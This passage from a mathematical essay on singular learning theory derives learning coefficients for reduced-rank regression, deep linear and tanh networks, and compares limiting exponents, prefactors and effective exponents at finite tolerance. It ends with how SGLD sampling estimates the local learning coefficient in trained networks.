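has M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs. A is an H × M matrix and B is an N × H matrix, so there are d = H(M + N) parameters. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because H limits the rank of the product BA. Suppose that the true map is an N × M matrix C of rank r ≤ H, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the inputs vary in every direction. Then K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of squared entries of BA − C, which therefore has the same exponent.

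Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, found λ and m for every choice of M, H, N and r:

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| M + H < N + r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| N + H < M + r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 | 1 |
| none of these, M + N + H + r even | Λ | 1 |
| none of these, M + N + H + r odd | Λ + 1/8 | 2 |

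Here Λ = [2(H + r)(M + N) + 2MN − (H + r)² − M² − N²]/8.

Suppose that M, H and N are all 10 and the true rank is 2. Then H + r = 12, the sum M + N + H + r is 32, and

λ = (480 + 200 − 144 − 100 − 100)/8 = 42.

A regular minimum with the same 200 parameters would have λ = 100.

### Where the 42 comes from

Suppose that A has rank a and B has rank b at some minimum. Small changes dA and dB change the product by dB·A + B·dA. This expression can equal any N × M matrix that maps the kernel of A into the image of B. That restriction removes (M − a)(N − b) of the MN dimensions and leaves

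Mb + Na − ab,

which is the rank of the Hessian.

The ranks a of A and b of B satisfy a + b ≤ H + r. Since BA has rank r, B must send a − r dimensions of the image of A to zero, and the kernel of B has only H − b dimensions. If a + b = H + r, the minima with these ranks form a smooth piece of the minimum set. The codimension of this piece, which is d minus its dimension, equals the Hessian rank, and its exponent is half that rank.

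For two 2 × 2 matrices with true rank 0, there are three such pieces. One has A = 0 and another has B = 0, each with codimension 4. The third, where both matrices have rank 1, has codimension 3, so the smallest exponent is 3/2.

In the example with width 10 and true rank 2, a + b = 12 and the codimension is 10(a + b) − ab = 120 − ab. As (a, b) runs from (2, 10) to (10, 2), it takes the values

100, 93, 88, 85, 84, 85, 88, 93, 100.

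The smallest value, 84, occurs at a = b = 6, and half of it is 42. A typical minimum at which A has rank 10 and B has rank 2 has a local exponent of 50, although it gives the same predictions as the minima with a = b = 6.

The general formula follows in the same way. Setting b = H + r − a and minimizing Mb + Na − ab over all real a gives a = (M − N + H + r)/2, where half the codimension is Λ. If this a is not a whole number, the two nearest whole numbers tie. Each gives a codimension larger by ¼, which adds 1/8 to λ, and the tie gives m = 2. With width 10 and true rank 1, for example, a + b = 11. The pieces with ranks (5, 6) and (6, 5) both have codimension 80, so λ = 40 and m = 2. The first three rows of the table apply when the best a lies outside the range that the matrix sizes allow.

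Counting dimensions proves only that λ is at most 42, because the exponent could be lower where the pieces meet, at minima with smaller ranks, as it is at the cusp. Aoyagi and Watanabe's theorem shows that λ is exactly 42. At the most singular minima, where A and B both have rank 2, the Hessian has rank 20 + 20 − 4 = 36. By the splitting lemma, the exponent there is 18 plus the exponent of what remains, which is the same problem for two 8 × 8 matrices whose product should be zero. The formula gives 24 for this smaller problem, so the total is 18 + 24 = 42. The Hessian alone would only place the exponent between 18 and 59.

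*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) lists the values for three inputs and five outputs. With three hidden units, λ is 9/2, 11/2, 13/2 and 15/2 for true ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. The multiplicity is 2 for true rank 0 and 1 for the other ranks. The dimension count agrees. For true rank 0, the codimension 3b + 5a − ab with a + b = 3 equals 9 at both (a, b) = (0, 3) and (a, b) = (1, 2).

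These numbers explain why the Bayesian information criterion penalizes unnecessarily large models too heavily. When statisticians use it to choose a rank, they base the penalty on the dimension of the set of matrices of at most that rank. For rank 3 this dimension is 15, so the penalty is 7.5 log n, which is correct only if the true rank is 3. If the true rank is 0, the penalty should be about 4.5 log n. Drton and Plummer cite simulations in which the criterion tends to choose ranks that are too small. Correcting the penalty is awkward because λ depends on the true rank, which is unknown, so they average over the possible true ranks.

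*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* tests numerical estimators on reduced-rank regression because this is one of the few singular models whose exact learning coefficients are known for every size and every true distribution.

### Deeper linear networks

In 2024, Aoyagi extended the formula to linear networks with any number of layers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, independently calculated the codimension of the minimum set and found that Aoyagi's λ is half that codimension.

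The result is easiest to explain when all L layers have the same width w. Of the w directions that a signal can take through the network, r carry the true map, and the other w − r must be blocked somewhere. On the largest pieces of the minimum set, exactly one layer blocks each of them. If layer i blocks e_i directions, then e₁ + … + e_L = w − r and the codimension is

r(2w − r) + ½[(w − r)² + e₁² + … + e_L²].

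The sum of squares is smallest when the layers share the blocking as evenly as possible. With width 10, true rank 2 and two layers, each layer blocks four directions, so the codimension is 36 + ½(64 + 32) = 84, as before. With three layers, the most even split is 3, 3 and 2, in any order, which gives a codimension of 79 and λ = 39.5.

Adding layers soon stops changing λ. It is 50, 42, 39.5 and 38 for one, two, three and four layers. With eight layers, each layer blocks one direction and λ = 36. Further layers block nothing, so λ stays at 36 even for a network with 100 layers and 10,000 parameters. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi observe that the codimension depends mainly on the width and not much on the depth.

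For unequal widths, subtract r from each of the L + 1 layer widths, including the input and output, and sort the results as δ₀ ≤ δ₁ ≤ … ≤ δ_L. Let ℓ be the largest index for which δ₀ + … + δ_ℓ ≥ ℓδ_ℓ. Let S be that sum, and let f be the fractional part of S/ℓ. Then

λ = ½ r(M + N − r) + ¼[S²/ℓ − (δ₀² + … + δ_ℓ²) + ℓf(1 − f)],

m = ℓ²f(1 − f) + 1.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi omit the final 1 from their formula for the multiplicity. This must be a slip, since without the 1 a regular minimum would have m = 0, and the m = 2 listed by Drton and Plummer would become 1. With the 1, the formula also gives m = L for a product of L single weights with target zero, as found above.

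The multiplicity does not level off with depth. For width 10 and true rank 2, it is 3 with 3 layers, 17 with 10 and 737 with 100. So extra layers still enlarge the near-minimal set, but through the logarithmic factor in its volume rather than the exponent.

If the true map is zero, λ does not depend on the order of the widths. A network with widths 2, 2, 3 has 10 parameters and one with widths 2, 3, 2 has 12, but in both the minimum set has codimension 4 and λ = 2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found this surprising, since reordering the widths can change the number of pieces in the minimum set and their codimensions.

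Half the codimension is an upper bound on λ for every analytic loss, because a typical point on a largest piece has at most that exponent. Linear networks attain the bound, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular". They expect the local exponent at each minimum of a linear network to be half the local codimension too, but leave this for future work. The cusp doesn't attain the bound, since its curve has codimension 1, which gives a bound of 1/2, and λ is 5/12.

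### Bounds for non-linear networks

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer,

y = Bσ(Ax),

where σ is an analytic activation function with σ(0) = 0. Suppose that the truth needs only H* of the H hidden units, which leaves h = H − H* redundant. At the minimum where all weights of the redundant units are zero, the weights of the other units behave like regular parameters and add (M + N)H*/2 to the exponent.

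The redundant units contribute less. Expanding σ as a Taylor series turns their output into a sum of monomials in the inputs, and each monomial's coefficient must be zero in all N outputs. These coefficients are polynomials in the weights, so those of high-degree monomials are already very small near the minimum and restrict the weights less.

Kurumadani states the resulting bound as a shopping problem. Each item is one such coefficient, and its price is the degree s of the monomial. Items at price s are on sale only if the s-th derivative of σ at zero is not zero, and there are N times as many of them as there are monomials of degree s in M variables. The budget is Mh, the number of input weights of the redundant units. The buyer takes the cheapest items first, may buy a fraction of the last one, and may buy at most Nh items in total. If Q is the number bought, then

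λ ≤ ½[(M + N)H* + Q].

With one input, one output, ten hidden units and a true function of zero, the capacity and d/2 are both 10. The odd derivatives of tanh at zero are non-zero, so there is one item of each size 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The capacity holds the first three items and a seventh of the fourth, so Q = 22/7 and λ ≤ 11/7, or about 1.57. For σ(x) = eˣ − 1, items of sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 fill the capacity exactly, and the bound is 2. Both bounds are exact because they agree with Aoyagi's 2009 formula for one input and evenly spaced sizes. For the swish function, x/(1 + e^(−x)), the sizes are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the bound is 1.75. Aoyagi's formula does not cover this case.

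If the truth is not zero, a redundant unit can also copy the input weights of a unit that the truth needs, with an output weight of zero. Consider a tanh network with one input, one output and two hidden units, of which the truth needs one. Here d/2 = 2. If all weights of the redundant unit are zero, the exponent is 3/2. If the unit copies the other one, let w be its output weight and v the difference between the two input weights. The needed unit can absorb any changes to the output of order w and wv, so the first term it cannot absorb is proportional to wv². In suitable coordinates,

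K ≈ u₁² + u₂² + w²v⁴,

so λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4. With one input and one output, copying gives an exponent at least as small as silence for up to nine redundant tanh units. The smaller of Kurumadani's two bounds again agrees with the exact learning coefficient for tanh networks with one input.

With two or more inputs, the bound can be too high. The excess can be calculated for reduced-rank regression, which is the special case σ(x) = x. Kurumadani's bound matches the first three rows of Aoyagi and Watanabe's table but not the last two. For equal widths w and true rank 0, it gives w²/2, which is a third higher than the exact value of 3w²/8 for even w. For width 10 and true rank 2, it gives 50 instead of 42. The value 50 is the exponent of the pieces where one matrix has rank 10 and the other has rank 2, so the bound does not account for the larger pieces where the ranks are more balanced.

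The gap arises because the proof covers only some of the coordinate patches of a resolution. In those patches, a certain matrix of derivatives has full rank. Where the matrix loses rank, other patches may have smaller ratios, and Kurumadani does not resolve them. If the matrix has full rank in every direction, the bound is exact.

For a tanh network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, where the true function needs only two hidden units, the bound is ½(40 + 80) = 60, compared with d/2 = 100. The bound assumes that certain functions of the inputs are linearly independent. For several inputs, Kurumadani's formula is consistent with upper bounds that Aoyagi published in 2013, but Kurumadani gives no exact value for comparison. For polynomial activations, he treats only the case where the true function is zero. With σ(x) = x² and all three widths equal to 10, each item uses 2 of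 the 100 available, so 50 items fit and the bound is 25. He also credits Aoyagi with the learning coefficient for rectified linear units, which Kurumadani's own theorem does not cover because they have kinks.

### Comparison

Unless otherwise noted in the table, the values below are for the most singular minimum of each model, where the matrix ranks or the weights are as small as the true distribution allows.

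| Model | d/2 | Half the Hessian rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x² − y³)², smooth point | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (x² − y³)², cusp | 1 | 0 | 5/12 | 1 |
| y = BAx, all widths 2, true rank 0 | 4 | 0 | 3/2 | 1 |
| y = BAx, 3 inputs, 3 hidden units, 5 outputs, true rank 0 | 12 | 0 | 9/2 | 2 |
| y = BAx, all widths 10, true rank 1 | 100 | 9.5 | 40 | 2 |
| y = BAx, all widths 10, true rank 2 | 100 | 18 | 42 | 1 |
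| Linear, 3 layers of width 10, true rank 2 | 150 | 18 | 39.5 | 3 |
| Linear, 10 layers of width 10, true rank 2 | 500 | 18 | 36 | 17 |
| tanh, 1 input, 10 hidden units, 1 output, truth zero | 10 | 0 | 11/7 | 1 |
| tanh, 1 input, 2 hidden units, 1 output, one unit needed, the other a copy | 2 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |
| tanh, all widths 10, two units needed, the others silent | 100 | 20 | at most 60 | not known |

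## When the exponent outweighs the prefactor at a finite tolerance

A smaller learning coefficient guarantees more near-minimal volume only as the tolerance ε goes to zero. At the tolerances that matter for a trained network, a basin with a larger coefficient can still have more volume if its prefactor is large enough, and the power law may not hold.

### The argument for the exponent

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) treat the prefactor as the meaningful measure of a basin only where the exponent is d/2. For neural networks, they compare exponents instead.

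For two minima with the same loss, the argument has four steps:

1. Near each minimum, V₁(ε) = c₁ε^(λ₁) and V₂(ε) = c₂ε^(λ₂), with λ₁ < λ₂.
2. The ratio of the volumes is V₁/V₂ = (c₁/c₂) ε^(−(λ₂−λ₁)).
3. As ε → 0, this ratio grows without bound, whatever the prefactors are.
4. So the basin with the smaller exponent is larger.

The first three steps are sound for small ε if neither volume has a logarithmic factor. The last step holds only below a certain tolerance, which we find by setting the ratio to 1:

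ε* = (c₁/c₂)^(1/(λ₂−λ₁)).

Suppose the first basin has a prefactor 10⁵⁰ times smaller and an exponent lower by 10. Then the crossover is at ε* = 10⁻⁵, so the first basin is larger at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and smaller at 10⁻⁴. If its exponent were lower by only 1, the crossover would be at 10⁻⁵⁰.

Prefactor ratios like 10⁵⁰ are not exotic, because a determinant multiplies the curvatures of many directions. But the difference in exponents also grows with the number of directions. Suppose that the first basin is completely flat in p directions where the second has eigenvalue 1, and that it is s times more sharply curved in q others. With a standard normal prior and the smooth cut-off e^(−K/ε), the ratio of the volumes is about s^(−q/2) ε^(−p/2) for small ε, so

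ε* = s^(−q/p).

For s = 10, the crossover tolerance is 0.1 if p = q and 10⁻¹⁰ if q = 10p. Multiplying both p and q by a thousand changes neither crossover, so the size of the network doesn't determine whether the exponent or the prefactor matters more.

If the two minima have the same λ and the same m, the ratio of their volumes tends to c₁/c₂, so only the prefactors determine which volume is larger. If λ is the same but m differs, the minimum with the larger m eventually has the larger volume as ε shrinks. But if m₁ = m₂ + 1 and c₁ is 100 times smaller than c₂, the crossover doesn't occur until log(1/ε) = 100, or ε ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

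Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) use the exponent at a fixed tolerance in *Almost Bayesian*. They model stochastic gradient descent as diffusion and state in one theorem that the time it takes to pass through a small neighbourhood of a minimum is proportional to ε^λ. The theorem doesn't include the volume's prefactor, so to rank two minima by λ alone, one would also have to know that their prefactors are similar or that ε is below the crossover.

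The crossover formula can also give a wrong answer when a power law does not yet hold at ε*. On the square from −2 to 2, the strip for K = ½w₁² has area 8√(2ε), and the ellipse with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 has area 20πε while it fits. The ellipse is never larger than the strip, because every point of the ellipse also lies in the strip. But inserting these prefactors into the formula gives ε* = 0.032 and predicts a larger ellipse above that tolerance. The prediction is wrong because the ellipse already extends past the edge of the square at ε = 0.032, so 20πε overstates its area.

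### The effective exponent

As a formula, the effective exponent is

λ(ε) = d log V/d log ε = ε V′(ε)/V(ε).

For interpreting networks, Bushnaq and colleagues propose keeping the tolerance ε finite rather than taking the limit ε → 0, and using 2λ(ε) as the effective number of parameters at that tolerance. They think a trained network implements an algorithm plus some noise, and that parameters that differ only in the noise should count as equivalent.

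We can recover the volume from the effective exponent by integration. If the largest excess loss in the region is 1, then

log V(ε) = log V(1) − ∫ λ(t) dt/t, with t running from ε to 1.

The volume at one tolerance therefore depends on the effective exponents at all larger tolerances. For two regions of equal total volume, the basin with the lower average effective exponent between ε and 1 (averaged on a logarithmic scale) is the larger one at ε. The prefactor is a summary of the same information. When m = 1,

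log c = log V(1) + ∫ (λ − λ(t)) dt/t, with t running from 0 to 1.

A basin has a large prefactor if its effective exponent stays below λ over a wide range of tolerances.

### A small quadratic term

Take one weight between −1 and 1, and let

K = δw² + w⁴

with a small positive δ. The Hessian is 2δ, so the minimum is regular and λ = ½. But if w² is much larger than δ, the quartic term dominates and the loss behaves like w⁴, whose exponent is ¼.

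The two terms are equal at w² = δ, where each of them is δ². To find the exact volume, let u be the positive solution of u² + δu = ε. Then K < ε when w² < u, so

V(ε) = 2√u and λ(ε) = ½(u + δ)/(2u + δ).

The effective exponent passes 3/8, halfway between its two extremes, at ε = ¾δ². For δ = 0.01:

| Tolerance ε | V(ε) | Length for w⁴ alone | Length from the Hessian | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
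| 10⁻² | 0.617 | 0.632 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.36 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0199 | 0.0632 | 0.0200 | 0.495 |

At ε = 10⁻², the Hessian law gives the length of the whole interval, which is more than three times the true value. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the law is almost exact.

Bushnaq and colleagues use the same example with δ = c². They print the crossover as c^(1/4), which must be a slip, because setting the two terms equal gives c⁴. For c = 0.1, c^(1/4) is about 0.56, while c⁴ is 10⁻⁴.

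### A small eigenvalue and a zero eigenvalue

The effective exponent also shows what happens when an ellipse outgrows its region, as in the earlier example with a shrinking eigenvalue. Take

K = ½(x² + δy²), with |y| ≤ 1.

The ellipse fits when ε ≤ δ/2, and the effective exponent is then exactly 1. As ε grows beyond δ/2, the set comes to resemble the strip for δ = 0, which has area 4√(2ε). The effective exponent falls to 0.61 at ε = δ and 0.51 at ε = 10δ, and it tends to ½ as ε increases further.

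For δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁴, the area is less than 0.1% smaller than the strip's. In general, if y runs from −R to R, a small eigenvalue δ behaves like a zero eigenvalue at tolerances well above δR²/2.

The limiting exponent does not depend on this threshold. In this example, raising the eigenvalue from 0 to 10⁻³⁰ doubles λ from ½ to 1, but noticeably changes the volume only when ε is near 10⁻³⁰ or below.

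### Many eigenvalues

Large networks have eigenvalues of many different sizes, and each one has its own threshold. The Gaussian calculation used earlier, with a normal prior of variance σ² in each direction, gives a volume proportional to the product of the factors 1/√(1 + σ²h_i/ε). Its slope is

λ(ε) = ½ Σ h_i/(h_i + ε/σ²).

An eigenvalue far above ε/σ² contributes ½, and one far below contributes almost nothing. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give this formula for a quadratic loss and identify it as half of David MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters (1992). They calculated the eigenvalues for each of the 144 attention heads and feedforward layers of the language model Pythia-1B, at 154 points in training. A single set of eigenvalues is enough to calculate the quadratic part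 of the effective exponent at every tolerance.

Whether λ(ε) settles at a definite value depends on the gaps in the spectrum. Set σ = 1 and suppose that 500 eigenvalues equal 1 and another 500 equal 10⁻¹⁰. The effective exponent then stays close to 250 as ε falls from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸. Over this range, it makes no difference whether the small eigenvalues are exactly zero. If the 1,000 eigenvalues are instead evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 10⁻¹⁰, there are 100 per factor of ten. The effective exponent is then about 200 at ε = 10⁻⁴, 250 at 10⁻⁵ and 300 at 10⁻⁶, and it doesn't level off until nearly all the eigenvalues contribute to it.

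Both spectra have an effective exponent λ(ε) of 250 at ε = 10⁻⁵, but the evenly spaced one has a near-minimal volume more than 10⁶⁰⁰ times larger, because its effective exponent was lower at every coarser tolerance. Even an accurate value of λ(ε) at a single tolerance therefore does not determine which basin is larger.

### From tolerance to sample size

Which tolerances are realistic depends on the amount of data. If we ignore the noise in the training loss, the Bayesian posterior after n examples weights each parameter by e^(−nK), so the posterior probability of an excess loss between t and t + dt is proportional to e^(−nt) dV(t). If V(t) = ct^λ, this is a gamma distribution with mean λ/n and standard deviation √λ/n. For λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the excess loss is 0.001, give or take 0.00003.

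Furman and Lau quote the corresponding result from Watanabe, in which λ/n is the leading term of the excess error of Bayesian predictions on new data. When V is not a pure power, we can find the typical tolerance by maximizing log V(ε) − nε, which gives

nε = λ(ε).

The data therefore select the tolerance at which the posterior explores a basin, and the effective exponent at that tolerance is the relevant one.

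Suppose the exponents in the example with ε* = 10⁻⁵ are 40 and 50. The Laplace integrals of the two basins are then equal at n ≈ 4.5 million, which agrees with n = λ/ε* for λ around 45. The rougher rule ε = 1/n would give a sample size of only 100,000.

For a single direction, the threshold is about 1/n rather than λ/n, because the directions share the total excess loss and each quadratic direction contributes 1/(2n) on average. The factor e^(−nK) corresponds to ε = 1/n in the formula for many eigenvalues, so with σ = 1, a direction counts if its eigenvalue is above 1/n. With a million examples, an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁴ counts fully and one of 10⁻⁸ does not.

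The limiting exponent works well at ordinary sample sizes if the flat directions are exactly flat and the others are clearly curved. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* tests this in linear models with Gaussian noise, where the probability of the data has a closed form. The Bayesian information criterion is off by (d/2 − λ) log n to leading order, as the theory predicts. With d/2 − λ = 10 and n = 10,000 examples, the error in the log-probability is 92.

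### Small changes in the loss

If a tiny eigenvalue can change λ, it may seem that λ is too unstable to describe a real network. In the family K_t = (x⁴ + tx² + y² + z²)² from Greenblatt, the exponent moves from 5/8 at t = 0 to ¾ or ½, depending on the sign of t. The volume at a fixed tolerance barely moves, and we can calculate by how much. For t = 0, it is

V(ε) = (8π/5) ε^(5/8),

and a small t multiplies it by approximately 1 − (5/12)tε^(−1/4). At ε = 10⁻⁴, changing t from 0 to 0.001 reduces the volume by 0.4%, and changing it to −0.001 increases it by 0.4%. The effective exponents are 0.626 and 0.624, although their limits are 0.75 and 0.5.

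For t = −0.001, the minimum set consists of two drop-shaped surfaces that meet at the origin. Each is about 0.03 long and 0.001 wide. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the near-minimal set is about 0.6 long and 0.2 wide, so the drops lie deep inside it. The threshold found earlier, about t⁴, is 10⁻¹² here. By the rule nε = λ(ε), this corresponds to more than 10¹¹ examples.

In two dimensions, the exponent cannot drop like this. Greenblatt cites a theorem by Karpushkin for functions of two variables. If such a function has exponent λ, then for any μ > 0, the near-minimal volume stays below Aε^(λ−μ) after any sufficiently small analytic change, with the same constant A for all such changes. The exponent can still rise, as it does when one adds a small quadratic term to a quartic loss.

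In the post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory), Dmitry Vaintrob draws a broader conclusion from the instability. He argues that almost every loss function has only regular minima, so the slightest mismatch between the network and the task should restore the exponent d/2, apart from small corrections due to the architecture. The theory would then correctly predict an uninteresting limit.

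The corrections aren't always small, though. The two-layer linear network of width 10 has 200 parameters, and λ = 42 when the true rank is 2. If we add tiny singular values to the true map so that its rank becomes 10, λ rises to 50, not to d/2 = 100. The remaining flat directions come from a symmetry that no change in the data can break, because replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ leaves BA unchanged for any invertible matrix G. This symmetry accounts for 50 of the original gap of 58 between λ and d/2. Vaintrob's objection is stronger for a tanh network with one hidden layer, because reordering the hidden units or flipping their signs gives no continuous flat directions.

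### The objection from finite tolerance

Even when a minimum is exactly singular, its limiting exponent may apply only at tolerances too small for any dataset to reach. Vaintrob argues this in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, using a tanh network with one input, one output, 128 hidden units and no biases, which gives 256 weights. The true function is zero and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution.

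He expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution, so the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. Because tanh is odd and analytic, only odd coefficients occur, and they fall off quickly. For weights of order 1, the k-th squared coefficient is roughly e^(−π√k). A coefficient whose square is far below 1/n has no influence on the posterior. With n examples, the influential ones therefore have k below about (log n/π)², and half of these are odd. Each contributes at most ½ to the effective exponent, so

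λ(ε) is at most about (log n)²/(4π²).

For a million examples, this is about 5. Vaintrob conjectures that the effective exponent actually grows in proportion to (log n)² until it reaches its limit. Results from a sampling experiment were consistent with this, but he warns that sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable and says he has no proof.

The post originally gave the limiting exponent as 64. With that exponent, the bound would rule out reaching the limit with fewer than about 10²² examples. In the comments, Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that the true exponent is much smaller. Vaintrob agreed and said that Watanabe had emailed him the same correction, but maintained that the basic problem remained.

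The correction makes a large difference for this network. Aoyagi's formula for tanh networks with one input, which gave 11/7 for ten redundant units, gives λ = 130/23 ≈ 5.65 for 128. The same bound now rules out the limit only below about three million examples. With a million hidden units, λ = 500 and the threshold rises to about 10⁶¹ examples. Both thresholds are rough because the bound ignores constant factors, but they suggest that Vaintrob's objection fails for the network he chose and holds for much wider ones of the same type.

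Whether the exponent outweighs the prefactor also depends on the architecture. Gerraty replied that λ need not grow with the number of hidden units. It can be independent of the width in a two-layer linear network, with or without a softmax at the output, and also in networks with rectified linear units. When it is, the amount of data needed to reach the limit need not grow with the width either. Vaintrob accepted this for linear networks.

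He objects to attributing effective exponents to a singularity, though he considers measuring them well founded at any finite scale. He also suggests that one reading, at the tolerance of interest, is usually enough for a rough estimate of the free energy. In his own example, where the effective exponent grows like (log n)², integrating it gives a free energy of λ(ε) log n/3, so the single reading overestimates the free energy by a factor of three.

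### Effective exponents as a reply

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, accept that practical estimates don't describe the exact loss. They decompose the distribution of text into patterns of decreasing strength, called modes, and drop the weakest. They prove that the estimated LLC changes only slightly if dropping these modes changes the loss and its gradient only slightly wherever the sampler goes. An estimate therefore describes an effective loss that lacks the finest detail of the data. Their bound loosens as the inverse temperature nβ rises, and they interpret nβ as setting the resolution of the estimate. An effective loss would also explain why estimates behave well at parameters that are not exact minima of the population loss.

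The theorem applies only when the term that holds the sampler near the trained parameters outweighs the loss, meaning that its strength γ exceeds nβ times the largest rate at which the gradient can change. In the formula for many eigenvalues, nβh/γ is then below 1 in every direction, so each direction contributes less than ¼, whereas each quadratic direction contributes ½ in the limit that defines λ. The theorem therefore covers only settings far from that limit. In the comments on his post, Vaintrob objected that Chen and Murfet simplify the data, while his example concerns the shape of the loss for fixed data.

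Defenders of effective exponents still need a principled way to choose ε. Bushnaq and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest using, for example, the variation between networks trained from different random seeds. Defenders also need to show that λ(ε) is roughly constant over some range around the chosen tolerance. If it isn't, no single exponent describes a network, and comparing two networks requires their whole λ(ε) curves.

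The critics have shown the gap between effective and limiting exponents mostly in small models that they can analyse. As an example from practice, Vaintrob proposes factoring a trained weight matrix into two smaller ones. He reports that the singular values of such matrices roughly follow a power law, i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so no gap separates the large values from those one might treat as zero. He says that the singular prediction then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but he leaves out the calculation. Settling the matter for a large network would require measuring λ(ε) over several powers of ten in ε to see whether it levels off.

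## Measuring exponents and volumes in trained networks

When a model has only two or three parameters, one can measure λ by drawing random points from a ball around a trained minimum and counting how many have an excess loss below ε, for several values of ε. But if the near-minimal set fills a fraction ε^λ of the ball and λ = 42, only about one draw in 10¹⁶⁸ lands in that set at ε = 10⁻⁴. For large networks, researchers instead take a random walk near the minimum and infer the exponent from the losses along the way, or they measure how far the near-minimal set extends in random directions.

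### From an average loss to an exponent

Suppose we could draw parameters with probability proportional to e^(−sK) for some large number s. If V(t) = ct^λ, the excess loss then follows the same gamma distribution as under the posterior, with s in place of n. Its mean is λ/s, and therefore

λ = s × (average excess loss).

The prefactor c cancels, so we don't need to know the volume itself. If V has a logarithmic factor, differentiating the negative log of the Laplace integral Z(s) gives an average excess loss of about λ/s − (m − 1)/(s log s).

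Lau and colleagues turn this into an estimator by setting s = nβ and replacing the population loss with the training loss:

λ̂ = nβ [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

The choice of β comes from Watanabe's work on the free energy. At inverse temperature β, the average of nL_n exceeds its minimum by about λ/β, while the free energy exceeds it by λ log n. The two agree at β = 1/log n. Furman and Lau print the factor in front as 1/β instead of β, which must be a slip, because it would make the result too large by a factor of (log n)².

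With this β, the typical excess loss is λ log n/n. For λ = 1,000 and a million examples, that is 0.0138, give or take 0.0004. When V is not a pure power, integration by parts shows that the ideal estimate is exactly the average of the effective exponent λ(t) over all tolerances t, with weights V(t)e^(−st). These weights peak where st = λ(t) and are small elsewhere, so the estimator gives the slope of the volume curve near a tolerance set by n and β.

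Fluctuations in the training loss add a random error of about √(λ/(2 log n)), based on the expansion that Lau and colleagues give for their average. For n = 1,000,000 examples, the error is about 6 when λ = 1,000 and 0.27 when λ = 2.

### The sampler, step by step

Nobody can draw exactly from this distribution for a large network. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added random noise:

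1. Start at the trained parameters w*.
2. Pick a small batch of b training examples and compute the gradient of their average loss.
3. Move by η/2 times the sum of two forces: −nβ times the gradient, and a pull γ(w* − w) back towards the start. Here η is the step size.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance η to every weight.
5. Record the batch losses along the way, discard those from the early steps (the burn-in), and average the rest.

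The pull toward the trained parameters, with strength γ, replaces the ball in the definition of the LLC. If the pull is too strong, it outweighs the loss and lowers the estimate. A quadratic direction with curvature h contributes ½nβh/(nβh + γ) instead of ½.

If the pull toward the starting point is too weak, the walk can leave the minimum being measured. A fixed pull has the same effect as a Gaussian prior, and a positive prior doesn't change the exponent, so with unlimited data even a perfect sampler would settle on the best minima anywhere. In the earlier example K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, the exponent at the starting point w* = −1 is ½. With a million examples and γ = 1, about 87% of the probability lies near the other minimum, and a perfect sampler would give an estimate of 0.28, compared with 0.50 when γ = 5.

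A real SGLD run would still return about ½ in both cases, because it would essentially never cross the barrier between the two minima. The estimate is local here because the sampler is slow. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their pulled version has the same coefficient as the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, and leave the conditions and the proof to future work.

The batches also add noise. If a single example's gradient has variance σ² in some direction, the batch noise increases the variance of each step in that direction by a fraction η(nβ)²σ²/(4b). For a million examples, a batch of 500, η = 10⁻⁷ and σ = 1, this is 26%, and the contribution of a quadratic direction is too high by about the same percentage.

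A large step size η also inflates the estimate. In a quadratic direction with total restoring force a = nβh + γ, finite steps multiply the long-run variance of the walk by 1/(1 − ηa/4). The variance is a third too large when ηa = 1, and the walk diverges when ηa reaches 4. The most sharply curved direction therefore limits the step size for all the others.

Lau and colleagues recommend checking the step size with the acceptance probability of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower sampler that rejects some proposed steps to correct for discretization error. They aim for an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95. They advise increasing the step size when acceptance is lower, but they must mean decreasing it, since smaller steps reduce the numerical error.

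### How far the sampler gets

Small steps require long runs. After T steps, a quadratic direction with a negligible pull has reached only a fraction 1 − e^(−aηT) of its final contribution. A completely flat direction has spread to a standard deviation of √(ηT), whereas the pull alone would let it spread to 1/√γ. The settings that Lau and colleagues report give the following distances:

| Experiment | η | Steps | √(ηT) | 1/√γ |
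|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear networks, 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Linear networks, 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.03 | 1 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Two-layer transformer | 10⁻³ | 200 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

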